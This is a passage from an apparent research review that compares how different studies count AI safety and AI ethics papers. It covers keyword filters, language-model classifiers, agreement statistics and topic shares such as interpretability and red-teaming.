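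Stanford HAI also calls security and safety the "fastest growing" area of responsible AI, which is true in its data only in absolute terms. In percentage terms, privacy grew faster from 2024 to 2025, by 33% compared with 23% for security and safety.

### When safety passed ethics

In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. They use this as part of the evidence for their argument that safety has become the dominant way of framing the risks of AI and has overshadowed ethics.

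Ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and its share rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety overtook it by growing much faster from a far smaller base. The three ethics conferences published 40% of ethics papers in 2020–2022 and 32% in 2023–2025, so ethics researchers were not moving to their own conferences.

Safety's overall lead over ethics is so small that moving 35 papers from safety to ethics, under 3% of the safety total, would reverse the order. Several of Silva and Oduro's rules for borderline cases could easily affect that many papers. For example, they class methods for training models on private data as ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a language model as safety.

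Safety's lead over ethics is much more secure at the seven machine-learning and language-processing conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers (6.4%) and 836 ethics papers (4.2%). About 210 papers would have to be reclassified from safety to ethics to reverse that lead. The ethics conferences had 377 ethics papers and 27 safety papers in 2025. The claim that safety has passed ethics is therefore well supported for mainstream technical conferences, at least under these definitions. For the field as a whole, it depends on how many ethics conferences the corpus includes.

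The AI Index shows no such turning point. It counted more papers on security and safety than on fairness and bias in 2019 (162 to 57) and in every year since. But Silva and Oduro's ethics class also includes privacy. Adding the Index's privacy papers to its fairness and bias papers gives 710 for 2025, against 641 for security and safety. Some papers may be counted twice in the 710, so the combined category may not be larger.

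## Why do counts of the same literature disagree?

Roytburg and Miller counted 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, and Silva and Oduro counted 6,408, but the two sets often contain different papers. Silva and Oduro compared the sets paper by paper and found that the teams mostly agree on what counts as ethics but mostly disagree on what counts as safety. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, and some from papers that one of the methods missed or misclassified.

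### A paper-by-paper comparison

Roytburg and Miller drew up their keyword lists after reading surveys of each field. The safety list includes both specific terms, such as "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the intended task), and common words, such as "testing" and "validation". Filtering by keyword cut the corpus from about 102,000 papers to 11,800. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the papers by title and abstract, in batches of eight, according to whether each paper's main contribution was to safety, to ethics or to neither. The model's instructions defined safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved.

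Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 5,446 came from conferences that Silva and Oduro also cover. They matched 4,317 of these by title, conference and year, and looked up how their own first pass had classified each one:

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
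| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The 27% for safety is generous, because it includes candidates that the second pass later dropped.

Silva and Oduro attribute the disagreement to definitions. This explains the 31% in the reliability class well, since Roytburg and Miller's definition includes reliability by name. Merging the safety and reliability classes would raise agreement on safety papers from 27% to 58%.

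That explanation works less well for the 32% in general machine learning, about 600 papers that one language model classified as contributing to safety and another as having no focus on safety, ethics or reliability. Silva and Oduro say that such papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. But Roytburg and Miller had instructed their model to judge a paper by its core focus and not its keywords, so either it failed to follow that instruction or Silva and Oduro's model missed a safety purpose in some of the abstracts.

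Definitions explain even less of the disagreement in the reverse comparison. A broad definition should cover nearly everything a narrow one does, yet the matched set contains only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that Silva and Oduro's first pass labelled as safety. Part of the shortfall arises because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings, and about a fifth of their papers had no match. Even with a rough allowance for both, their count seems to include only about a third of the safety papers it could have included.

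The most likely cause is the keyword filter. Roytburg and Miller's list has "jailbreaking" but not "jailbreak", and "AI alignment research" but not "alignment". It has no term for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). An abstract that used only the missing words would not have reached the language model.

### Papers on the boundary

Four kinds of paper change class most easily. The table also shows how each would probably fare under two other broad counts: the Research Almanac's, which follows the rules in ETO's *How we define AI safety*, and Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search.

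| Paper | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | ETO | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on an image classifier | Safety | Reliability | Safety | Safety, if the abstract says "adversarial attack" |
| A robot that avoids dangerous states while it learns | Safety | Unclear, often general machine learning | Safety | Safety, if the abstract says "safe" |
| An explanation of a credit decision for the applicant | Safety or ethics | Ethics | Safety | Only if the abstract names a harm |
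| Gender bias in a chatbot | Ethics | Usually ethics | Safety | Safety |

Silva and Oduro exclude attacks on vision models from the safety class because they did not want every gain in reliability to count as safety. They do include attacks on language models, so a research group's papers start to count when it switches from image models to language models, even if its methods stay the same. Some of the growth since 2022 may therefore reflect a change in the models people attack more than a change in the harms they want to prevent.

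People who classify papers by hand have the same difficulty. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* is a hand-built list of research on the safety of transformative AI (systems that would change society profoundly). Hendrycks's agenda for "ML safety" treats robustness as a safety problem, but one of the database's curators called some of his papers "very borderline", on the grounds that the work would happen even if nobody were worried about transformative AI. Whether work would happen anyway is a sensible test of what a field adds, but abstracts rarely contain the information needed to apply it.

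**Safe reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward. Preventing accidents during the trials is one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda that Roytburg and Miller draw on. "Conservative" reinforcement learning sounds similar but usually has another aim. It trains a system on a fixed record of past decisions and gives low estimates to actions the record doesn't cover, so that the system doesn't choose them just because it overestimates their results. The benefit is often just better performance, and Silva and Oduro use such a paper as their example of general machine-learning work with safety vocabulary.

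**Explainability.** Silva and Oduro classify explainability papers by purpose. They count work on how models reason in general as safety, even when it studies a toy model. They count explaining a decision to a person it affects as ethics, and explaining a narrow model's output to its users as reliability. All three kinds of work can use the same technique, and an abstract may not say who the explanation is for. The 344 explainability papers in the comparison were spread over all four classes.

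Papers on bias in language models can be classed as either ethics or safety. Silva and Oduro normally class social bias as ethics, but a test of whether a chatbot's guardrails block biased output could count as safety. Roytburg and Miller gave their model a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms as an example of ethics and a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety. A paper on reducing sexist output fits both examples.

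Allowing only one class per paper makes such cases worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped safety and ethics research using 3,550 papers and recommended that the two fields work together on "bridging problems". Anyone who must count each paper as either safety or ethics will classify work on those problems more or less arbitrarily.

ETO's rules could also lower its count of conference papers in particular. ETO considers an article less likely to be safety research if it stresses benchmark gains as evidence of its value. Many machine-learning papers do this, and 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study rely on automated metrics.

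### How classifier errors change a share

Even two teams with the same definition can report different shares if their classifiers make different errors, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers, of which 200 (2%) are about safety. A classifier with 80% recall finds 160 of them. It also wrongly labels 2% of the other 9,800 papers as safety papers, which adds 196. In total it labels 356 papers as safety papers, or 3.56% of the corpus, and its precision is only 45% (160 out of 356).

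Now suppose the true share triples to 6%. The same classifier finds 480 of the 600 safety papers and wrongly adds 188 others, so it reports 6.68%. The measured share has grown by 88%, compared with 200% for the true share. Precision has risen to 72% although the classifier is unchanged.

The general relationship is:

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false-positive rate is the fraction of non-safety papers that the classifier labels as safety. Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

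true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The corrected share is (3.56% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 2%, in the first case and (6.68% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 6%, in the second. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The change in percentage points is again more reliable than the ratio. In the example, the measured share rose by 3.12 points, which is 78% of the true rise of 4 points.

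The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. In the first case, the true share would be 3.2% if the false-positive rate were 1%, but 0.7% if it were 3%. Hand-checking 1,000 randomly chosen non-safety papers would leave a margin of error of nearly one percentage point either way, so a useful correction for a rare topic needs several thousand checks.

Error rates from an unrepresentative sample can produce impossible estimates, as Roytburg and Miller's tests show. Roytburg and Miller ran their keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. The safety keywords had a recall of 91% and a false-positive rate of 41%. But in the real run, only 12.8% of NeurIPS papers matched any keyword, safety or ethics. Putting 12.8% into the formula gives a true share of about −58%.

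One possible reason is that Roytburg and Miller used a stricter filter in the real run than in the test. Another is that most of the false positives were ethics papers that happened to contain a safety term, and a random set of conference papers includes few of those. The recall figure is doubtful too, because the 75 safety papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, and keywords taken from a survey will naturally do well on the papers it cites.

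The formula also assumes that error rates stay the same from year to year, which is risky for keywords. For example, one of Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords is "human feedback", which matches papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, RLHF papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because RLHF had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice. A count based on such a term alone would include more false positives every year, and would overstate growth instead of hiding it.

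### Do false positives explain the keyword count's slow growth?

Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword share grew by only a third between 2022 and 2025, while the conference tracker's narrow share grew sixfold. A constant false-positive rate in the keyword search could explain the difference. If the tracker's shares of 1.0% and 6.1% were exactly right, a keyword search with 67% recall and an 8.4% false-positive rate would produce Chalkidis and Søgaard's 9% and 12%.

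Those error rates are plausible for a list containing "risk" and "threat", but this is weak evidence because, with two unknown rates and only two years to match, some pair will nearly always fit. The corpora also differ, because Chalkidis and Søgaard include language-processing conferences and the tracker doesn't.

More importantly, many of these "false positives" are papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard meant to count, so their broad definition would lower the measured growth even with a perfect classifier. Adding Silva and Oduro's ethics papers to their safety papers gives a rough idea of how much. At the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, the combined share was 10.6% in 2025. In 2021–2022 it was probably 4% to 5%, assuming ethics papers were divided between those conferences and the ethics conferences as they were in 2020–2022 overall.

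So a broad definition could reduce the growth from sixfold to somewhere between twofold and threefold, but the keyword count grew by only a third. False positives may explain the remaining difference, and so may topics outside Silva and Oduro's two classes, such as factual accuracy, which is part of one of the two largest areas in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not measure their error rates, so nobody can yet tell these explanations apart. Hand-checking a random sample of papers from 2022 and another from 2025 would make that possible.

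### Reading a kappa score

None of the conference counts comes with precision and recall figures for the whole corpus. Silva and Oduro instead measured agreement with Gemma 4, on 400 papers for the first pass and 454 for the second.

Raw agreement can mislead. If two people each label 90% of papers "yes" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

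In the second pass, the models agreed on 85% of papers about whether the abstract mentions harm to people, and on 85% about whether safety or ethics is more than a side note. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70 for the harm label but only 0.46 for the side-note label, on which every confirmed count depends. Abstracts divide fairly evenly on harm, so chance would produce only about 50% agreement. Chance agreement was much higher on the side-note question because Silva and Oduro's model confirmed 77% of the candidates.

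For this reason, Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one label dominates. AC1 is 0.79 for the side-note label. Both scores are legitimate, but AC1 offers only limited reassurance, because the sample is small enough that kappa could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.61.

The dominant label only partly explains the low kappa. If both models had confirmed 77% of candidates, chance agreement would have been about 65% and kappa about 0.58. A kappa of 0.46 implies chance agreement of about 72%, so Gemma must have confirmed roughly 92%. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore papers that Silva and Oduro's model dropped as side notes and Gemma would have kept. Using Gemma's labels would raise the total of confirmed safety and ethics papers from 6,408 to about 7,700.

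The author who reviewed the disputed cases usually sided with the stricter model on this question. Across all labels, she agreed with the study's model in 96 of 131 disputes (73%). She saw only the hard cases, so this figure is not an accuracy rate for the study.

The models agreed much more often on the screening step, but they still differed on 2% of papers. That is about 1,400 papers, compared with the 8,374 that Silva and Oduro kept. The disagreements mostly cancel out in the total, as Gemma would have kept 12.5% of papers instead of 12.1%. They have more effect on which papers are in the set.

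Roytburg and Miller report an even higher kappa, 0.925, between two people who checked 120 of the language model's decisions. This figure appears to be raw agreement, because they also report that the two people agreed on 111 of the 120, which is exactly 92.5%. If each person had accepted half the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still good. However, all 120 papers had already passed the keyword filter, so the check could not detect relevant papers that the filter had missed.

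### Two narrow counts with one scheme

The tracker and the ten-venue study both put safety's share in 2025 at a little over 6%, but the counts are not independent. Both use DeepSeek models, and their methods are similar in other ways.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the post that presents the tracker, calls its safety class "frontier & misalignment" and another class "truthfulness, reliability & XAI" (explainable AI). Silva and Oduro use the same labels. Their 19 safety topics include all 17 of the tracker's, even rare ones such as "model organisms" and "AI welfare". The two additions are evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and third-party auditing.

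This match is too close to be a coincidence, but it is unclear whether one team borrowed from the other or both adapted a common source. Silva and Oduro do not cite the tracker, and say they adapted their safety topics from two published research agendas, Anthropic's and the Singapore Consensus. The tracker's developers published their classification instructions but do not say in the post where the scheme came from.

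The shared classification scheme is a bigger concern than the shared model family. When Gemma applied Silva and Oduro's definitions, it chose the same class as DeepSeek, out of four, for 95% of papers, so the results do not depend heavily on DeepSeek. But Gemma used the same class boundaries, so this test could not detect a flaw in them.

The two counts also seem to include different papers. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences, or 13% of its safety papers, while Silva and Oduro have 127 from ten conferences, or 6%. The tracker covers two more years, but its 2026 data alone could not explain why the counts differ in the early 2020s. Adversarial robustness is the tracker's largest topic in that period, while Silva and Oduro have interpretability well ahead in 2020. One team may be counting attacks on vision models that the other leaves out, or filing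 similar papers under red-teaming. Matching the two lists by title, as Silva and Oduro did with Roytburg and Miller's list, would show how much of the agreement at 6% comes from the same papers.

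## Which topics made up safety research before 2023?

In journals and conference proceedings, most safety research before 2023 was about making models more robust or easier to explain. Research on keeping advanced AI systems aligned with human goals made up a much smaller share. People worried about misalignment compiled collections with a different mix, partly because they deliberately left out most robustness research.

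### A separate search for each topic

In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic of the University of Zagreb made an early attempt to count AI safety papers. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019, using queries for eleven topics, including explainability, fairness, value alignment and AI policy. They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, then ran them on all three databases.

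Researchers found that work on AI safety had grown significantly since 2015, and that explainability and interpretability contributed more to the growth than any other topic. Adversarial robustness and AI ethics also grew strongly. Value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people value) grew quickly from a low base. Few papers dealt with reward hacking or interruptibility (whether people can stop a running system), and almost none dealt with AI policy before 2018.

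Tuning a query this way controls its precision but not its recall, which favours topics with a distinctive vocabulary. Juric and colleagues left out verification, for example, because no query returned clean enough results. Papers on explainability usually contain that word or a close variant, whereas a paper on liability for faulty AI systems may never contain the phrase "AI policy". Explainability's lead may therefore be smaller than it looks.

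Many of the explainability papers were probably about building simple models or extracting simple rules from complicated ones, rather than looking inside neural networks. "Deep learning" was a keyword on 1,910 papers, but "decision trees" was on 1,017 and "fuzzy systems" on 929. People can often read the rules of decision trees and fuzzy systems directly.

Juric and colleagues considered most of the technical problems unsolved. They noted that researchers had not agreed on what an explanation is, and that no algorithm was both highly accurate and explainable. They also doubted that explanations would help much in the long run, because a system could give one that was plausible but false. Paper counts could not confirm their view that value alignment was the most important long-term topic, which they based on the argument that a system more capable than people would have no incentive to harm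 them if it shared their goals.

Their best-known complaint about policy research was that there were many papers on AI governance but a severe lack of concrete proposals. This was also partly a matter of judgement, because they could not have measured how many papers contained a proposal. They said they had not read all the papers they counted.

### Following the citations

Citations can help researchers find papers that use unexpected words. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, ETO's parent centre, maintains a Map of Science that groups papers into clusters based on the citations between them. Toner and Acharya used it to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

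They began with a list of keywords and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one and at least half the papers were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped the clusters in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers:

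| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
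| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or human feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | Other ways for people to help train robots | 435 | 62% |

Applying the relevance estimates gives about 5,600 papers on robustness, 4,200 on interpretability and 2,900 on reward learning. The first cluster accounts for a third of the total. The reward learning figure is the least certain because Toner and Acharya, in their appendix, put the relevant share of the last two clusters at 56% and 59%. Using those shares would reduce the figure to about 2,500.

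The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014. That year, a paper by Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich. Output grew slowly from 2015 and much faster from around 2017. Interpretability research also grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. The United States published the most interpretability papers, with the European Union close behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged European work on the topic, because people thought the law might give them a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Chinese researchers published far more on robustness than on interpretability.

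Reward learning grew less steeply because it already had a base in robotics. The most cited work in its three clusters is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya found that reward learning fit awkwardly with safety because much of the work seemed to be meant for other purposes, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The count of 2,900 papers is therefore a poor estimate of how much research was meant to prevent misalignment.

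Adversarial examples are also prominent partly because of the keywords. Toner and Acharya searched for "adversarial example" and "machine learning security" but left out "distributional shift", where conditions differ from those a model was trained on, because the term is common throughout machine learning. The list of 42 clusters could therefore have missed one on that problem. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn researchers away from related problems, but their data can't show whether this happened if the search missed some of those problems.

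Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, including work on superintelligence. Its second most cited publication is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The cluster did not qualify because fewer than half its papers were AI papers, and they describe it separately. They judged about 41% of its papers relevant, so including those would add only about 500 papers.

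Searching the same map with different keywords gives a different mix of topics. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a study by Toney and Probasco, who took their keywords from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk. They found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched those keywords. The clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, and the most common topics included privacy, explainability and robustness. Privacy does not appear in Toner and Acharya's results because they did not search for it.

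ETO notes that the Research Almanac found about the same number of safety articles over five years, but offers this only as a very rough comparison. The total of 29,858 includes every article in the 18 clusters, even though up to three quarters of the articles in a cluster could have matched none of the keywords.

### Does "robust" produce the result?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the literature to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They think this idea puts off researchers who approach safety from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt predictions of catastrophe more likely to resist safety measures.

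They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained three things:

- a term for AI or machine learning;
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "model", "data", "online" or "delete".

The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. Screening titles and abstracts, then reading the remaining papers in full, left 383. To qualify, a paper had to be mainly about AI, give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and offer something useful beyond a single application.

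Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk, building on a scheme from the AI company DeepMind. From most to least common, they are:

| Risk type | What the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Models that fail on mislabelled, unusual or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | Opaque models, and violations of privacy or ethical principles |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or design choices, and models that are slow to retrain |
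| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break safety constraints while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberately altered inputs and poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, and existential risk |

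They conclude that safety research mostly continues the work of older kinds of safety engineering, such as aviation safety, on failures that already occur. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that about two thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete way to reduce a risk, and that a very small fraction deal explicitly with human extinction.

Many papers may address misalignment even though few mention extinction. The fourth category includes work on systems that pursue the wrong goals, and one of its most cited papers describes training language models to follow instructions using human feedback. A researcher could do such work out of worry about catastrophe without mentioning it in the paper.

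A more serious objection is that the search terms produce the result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, where it often means that a method still works when the data are noisy or contain outliers. The largest category was noise and outliers. The query has no equivalent term for catastrophe, loss of control or deception, so it finds a paper on those subjects only if the paper also contains "safe", "robust" or "align".

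The search must also have used some restriction that is missing from both the printed query and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's description of their method. Words such as "model" and "data" appear in most AI abstracts, so the query's third condition excludes very little. ETO counted 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. If even 1% of them met all three conditions, the search would have returned about 12,000 papers instead of 2,666. It's hard to say which topics the missing restriction favoured without knowing what it was.

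Their method partly addresses this objection. They discarded 86% of the candidate papers by hand, which should have removed most of those that used "robust" but weren't about safety. The citation search started from a set of papers that included several on alignment, such as *AI safety via debate*, which should have shifted the result toward alignment. The choice of "robust" was also defensible, because older technical agendas counted robustness as part of safety, as Silva and Oduro note.

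These replies are only partly convincing. Screening by hand only removes papers, and the citation search supplied just 4% of the candidates. The noise category still includes papers on ordinary problems such as low classification accuracy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that they left out online forums and most preprints, where a lot of safety research first appears.

Other studies are a better test because they searched for long-term topics by name. Juric and colleagues searched for value alignment, reward hacking and interruptibility, and found far fewer papers on them than on explainability. Toner and Acharya's keywords included "corrigibility", "superintelligence" and "AI alignment", but the only cluster they found on such ideas was the small one on AI futures. The scarcity of this work in the formal literature therefore doesn't depend on the word "robust".

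The order of the other categories probably depends on the search. Adversarial examples dominate Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters, but adversarial attacks rank sixth of eight in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review. Their evidence shows that a lot of published safety research deals with present-day failures, but it only weakly supports any particular percentage. It also can't settle whether the field should include ordinary robustness, because they assumed that it does when they wrote the search query.

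### Counts from inside the alignment community

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* in December 2020, mainly to help donors compare organisations working on the safety of transformative AI. Its core consists of about 360 papers, books and reports that these organisations produced between 2016 and 2020. It also lists about 570 other items, including older works and blog posts, but its coverage of these is less complete.

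Riedel and Deibel included a work in their database only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it. They chose this rule partly to avoid listing every paper on adversarial examples, most of which they thought were written for other reasons. The database therefore mostly leaves out adversarial examples, the largest topic in Toner and Acharya's clusters. Riedel and Deibel divided the works they included into technical safety and "meta" safety, which covers subjects such as forecasting, governance and strategy.

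Judging researchers' motives was difficult. One researcher complained in the comments that the database included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted a more cited one that the same first author had written that year without them. He suspected that the curators were guessing researchers' motives from their organisation's reputation. A curator conceded that there were probably such inconsistencies and said he would drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers.

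The database also showed a fall in technical research, from 73 papers in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Including work from outside the safety organisations made the fall smaller (92 to 82), and adding blog posts turned it into a rise (125 to 161). Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

A likely explanation for the fall is that the database was incomplete. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, built a larger collection from it and added posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They also saw a recent fall in the number of arXiv preprints and suspected that their collection was incomplete.

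*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* tests whether missing papers caused the fall in technical research that Riedel and Deibel saw. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers that alignment papers cite, and ran it on arXiv's AI section. When they added every paper that scored above 75%, the fall became a rapid rise. The researchers chose that cutoff after skimming the results, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Missing papers probably caused at least part of the fall, but this would not explain why it affected only technical research.

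Kirchner and colleagues did not choose their topics in advance. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and had an algorithm divide the texts into five groups. They then skimmed the articles and named the groups:

- **Agent alignment** is about systems that take actions in an environment.
- **Tool alignment** is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
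- **Value alignment** is about learning what people want and keeping systems from acting against it.
- **Alignment foundations** is about the basic concepts and theory.
- **AI governance** is about the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.

The topics that lead the other counts don't have their own groups here. In a summary of these groups, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists interpretability and scalable oversight under tool alignment, and adversarial training under both tool and agent alignment. The five groups are also less distinct than their names imply, because the algorithm will divide any collection into groups, and Kirchner and colleagues found that forum posts and preprints formed a continuum.

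Most of the work on foundations appeared on the Alignment Forum. A few researchers wrote a large part of it, and it had little connection with more applied work, though it included most of the field's seminal writing. *Unintentional AI Safety Research* cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half the respondents called the forum their primary platform for sharing research. A search of journals and proceedings would therefore have missed much of this topic. Counting posts would overstate the amount of research, because a typical post contains less than a typical paper. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about.

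### What the older studies agree on

All the studies that measured growth found that safety research grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. In all the searches of scholarly databases, robustness and explainability were among the largest topics, and work explicitly about catastrophe or the control of very advanced systems was rare.

The studies' agreement on the main topics is weaker evidence, because their categories were not independent. Juric and colleagues, like Toner and Acharya, drew on a 2018 DeepMind article that divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also built on a DeepMind scheme. But the categories did not determine how many papers each topic would have, so the finding that there was little research on long-term alignment is more independent.

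The database searches also found research on similar systems. Toner and Acharya's largest clusters were about image classifiers, other neural networks and robots, and they rejected a cluster on language processing because only about 16% of it seemed relevant to interpretability. The main technical themes in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review were reinforcement learning, classification and adversarial attacks. Of these older studies, only Kirchner and colleagues' featured language models prominently, as the typical example of tool alignment.

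## How did the mix of topics change after 2022?

After 2022, AI safety research at the main conferences shifted to large language models. The number of papers on attacking, training and restricting these models grew faster than the number on understanding them. Interpretability therefore made up a smaller share of papers, although it was almost certainly still the largest single topic in 2025.

Most of the evidence comes from the conference tracker and Silva and Oduro's ten-venue study. The two counts match well for recent years but differ on which topic led before 2023.

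### Two topic tables

| Topic | Tracker (three conferences, 2019–2026) | Share | Silva and Oduro (ten conferences, 2020–2025) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | 761 | 35% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | 398 | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | 127 | 6% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% | 422 | 19% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% | 124 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% | 113 | 5% |
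| All other topics | 267 | 11% | 237 | 11% |
| Total | 2,328 | | 2,182 | |

The same six topics make up about 89% of the papers in both counts, and interpretability is the largest topic in both. Policy and governance makes up about 1% of each.

Both columns mostly describe recent work, because safety's share of accepted papers rose quickly after 2023. Papers from 2024 onwards make up 91% of the tracker's total and 85% of Silva and Oduro's, so a topic could have led the field in 2020 and still be near the bottom of either column. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to group papers from across AI research between 2020 and 2025 by meaning, and reported that safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth in both publications and citations.

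The two counts differ most on adversarial robustness, where the tracker has far more papers. Silva and Oduro, however, have many more on red-teaming. Together, the two topics account for 25% of safety papers in each count. A paper that invents a jailbreak and proposes a defence fits either topic, so the two teams' models probably assigned similar papers to different topics.

Silva and Oduro's validation could not have detected this, because it did not check the boundary between red-teaming and adversarial robustness. They sorted their 19 topics into seven groups, and those two topics are in the same group. A second language model chose the same group for 85% of the papers they tested (a kappa of 0.83), which is much better agreement than on whether safety was more than a side note. It is safer to compare the two topics' combined total across years.

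The gap in interpretability, 35% in Silva and Oduro against 28% in the tracker, is harder to explain. The tracker's share was probably lower throughout, perhaps because it leaves out the language-processing conferences. The tracker also includes 2026, which supplied 43% of its papers, but a fall that year is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the tracker's share up to 2025 had matched Silva and Oduro's, its 2026 share would have to be about 19%, a very steep drop from the one-third they found in 2025.

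### How far did interpretability fall?

Silva and Oduro report that interpretability and monitoring fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. They describe this as a change from understanding models to attacking and constraining them.

The 60% combines three of the seven groups: one for red-teaming and adversarial robustness, one for alignment training, and one for safeguards and several kinds of evaluation. Researchers who train models to act on human values might not describe that work as "constraining" them.

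The 2020 figure is based on 19 of 34 papers. If one treats those 34 as a sample of the work researchers might have published that year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 71%. Silva and Oduro's chart marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable, but their main comparison starts in 2020.

Their totals allow a better comparison. Subtracting the papers from 2020 and 2025 leaves 866 from the four years between:

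| Group | 2020 | 2021–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (56%) | 343 (40%) | 417 (33%) |
| Attacks, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations | 6 (18%) | about 430 (50%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Scalable oversight, multi-agent safety and governance | 3 (9%) | about 70 (8%) | about 90 (7%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (18%) | 23 (3%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 866 | 1,282 |

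Compared with 2021–2024, interpretability's share fell by about 7 percentage points, not 23. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, given how large the two sets are. But two thirds of the papers in the middle column are from 2024, so the comparison mostly reflects a recent decline and provides little information about 2021 or 2022.

The number of interpretability papers rose 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the conferences roughly tripled in size. Interpretability therefore grew from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers. Its share of safety papers fell only because the number of papers on other safety topics grew faster.

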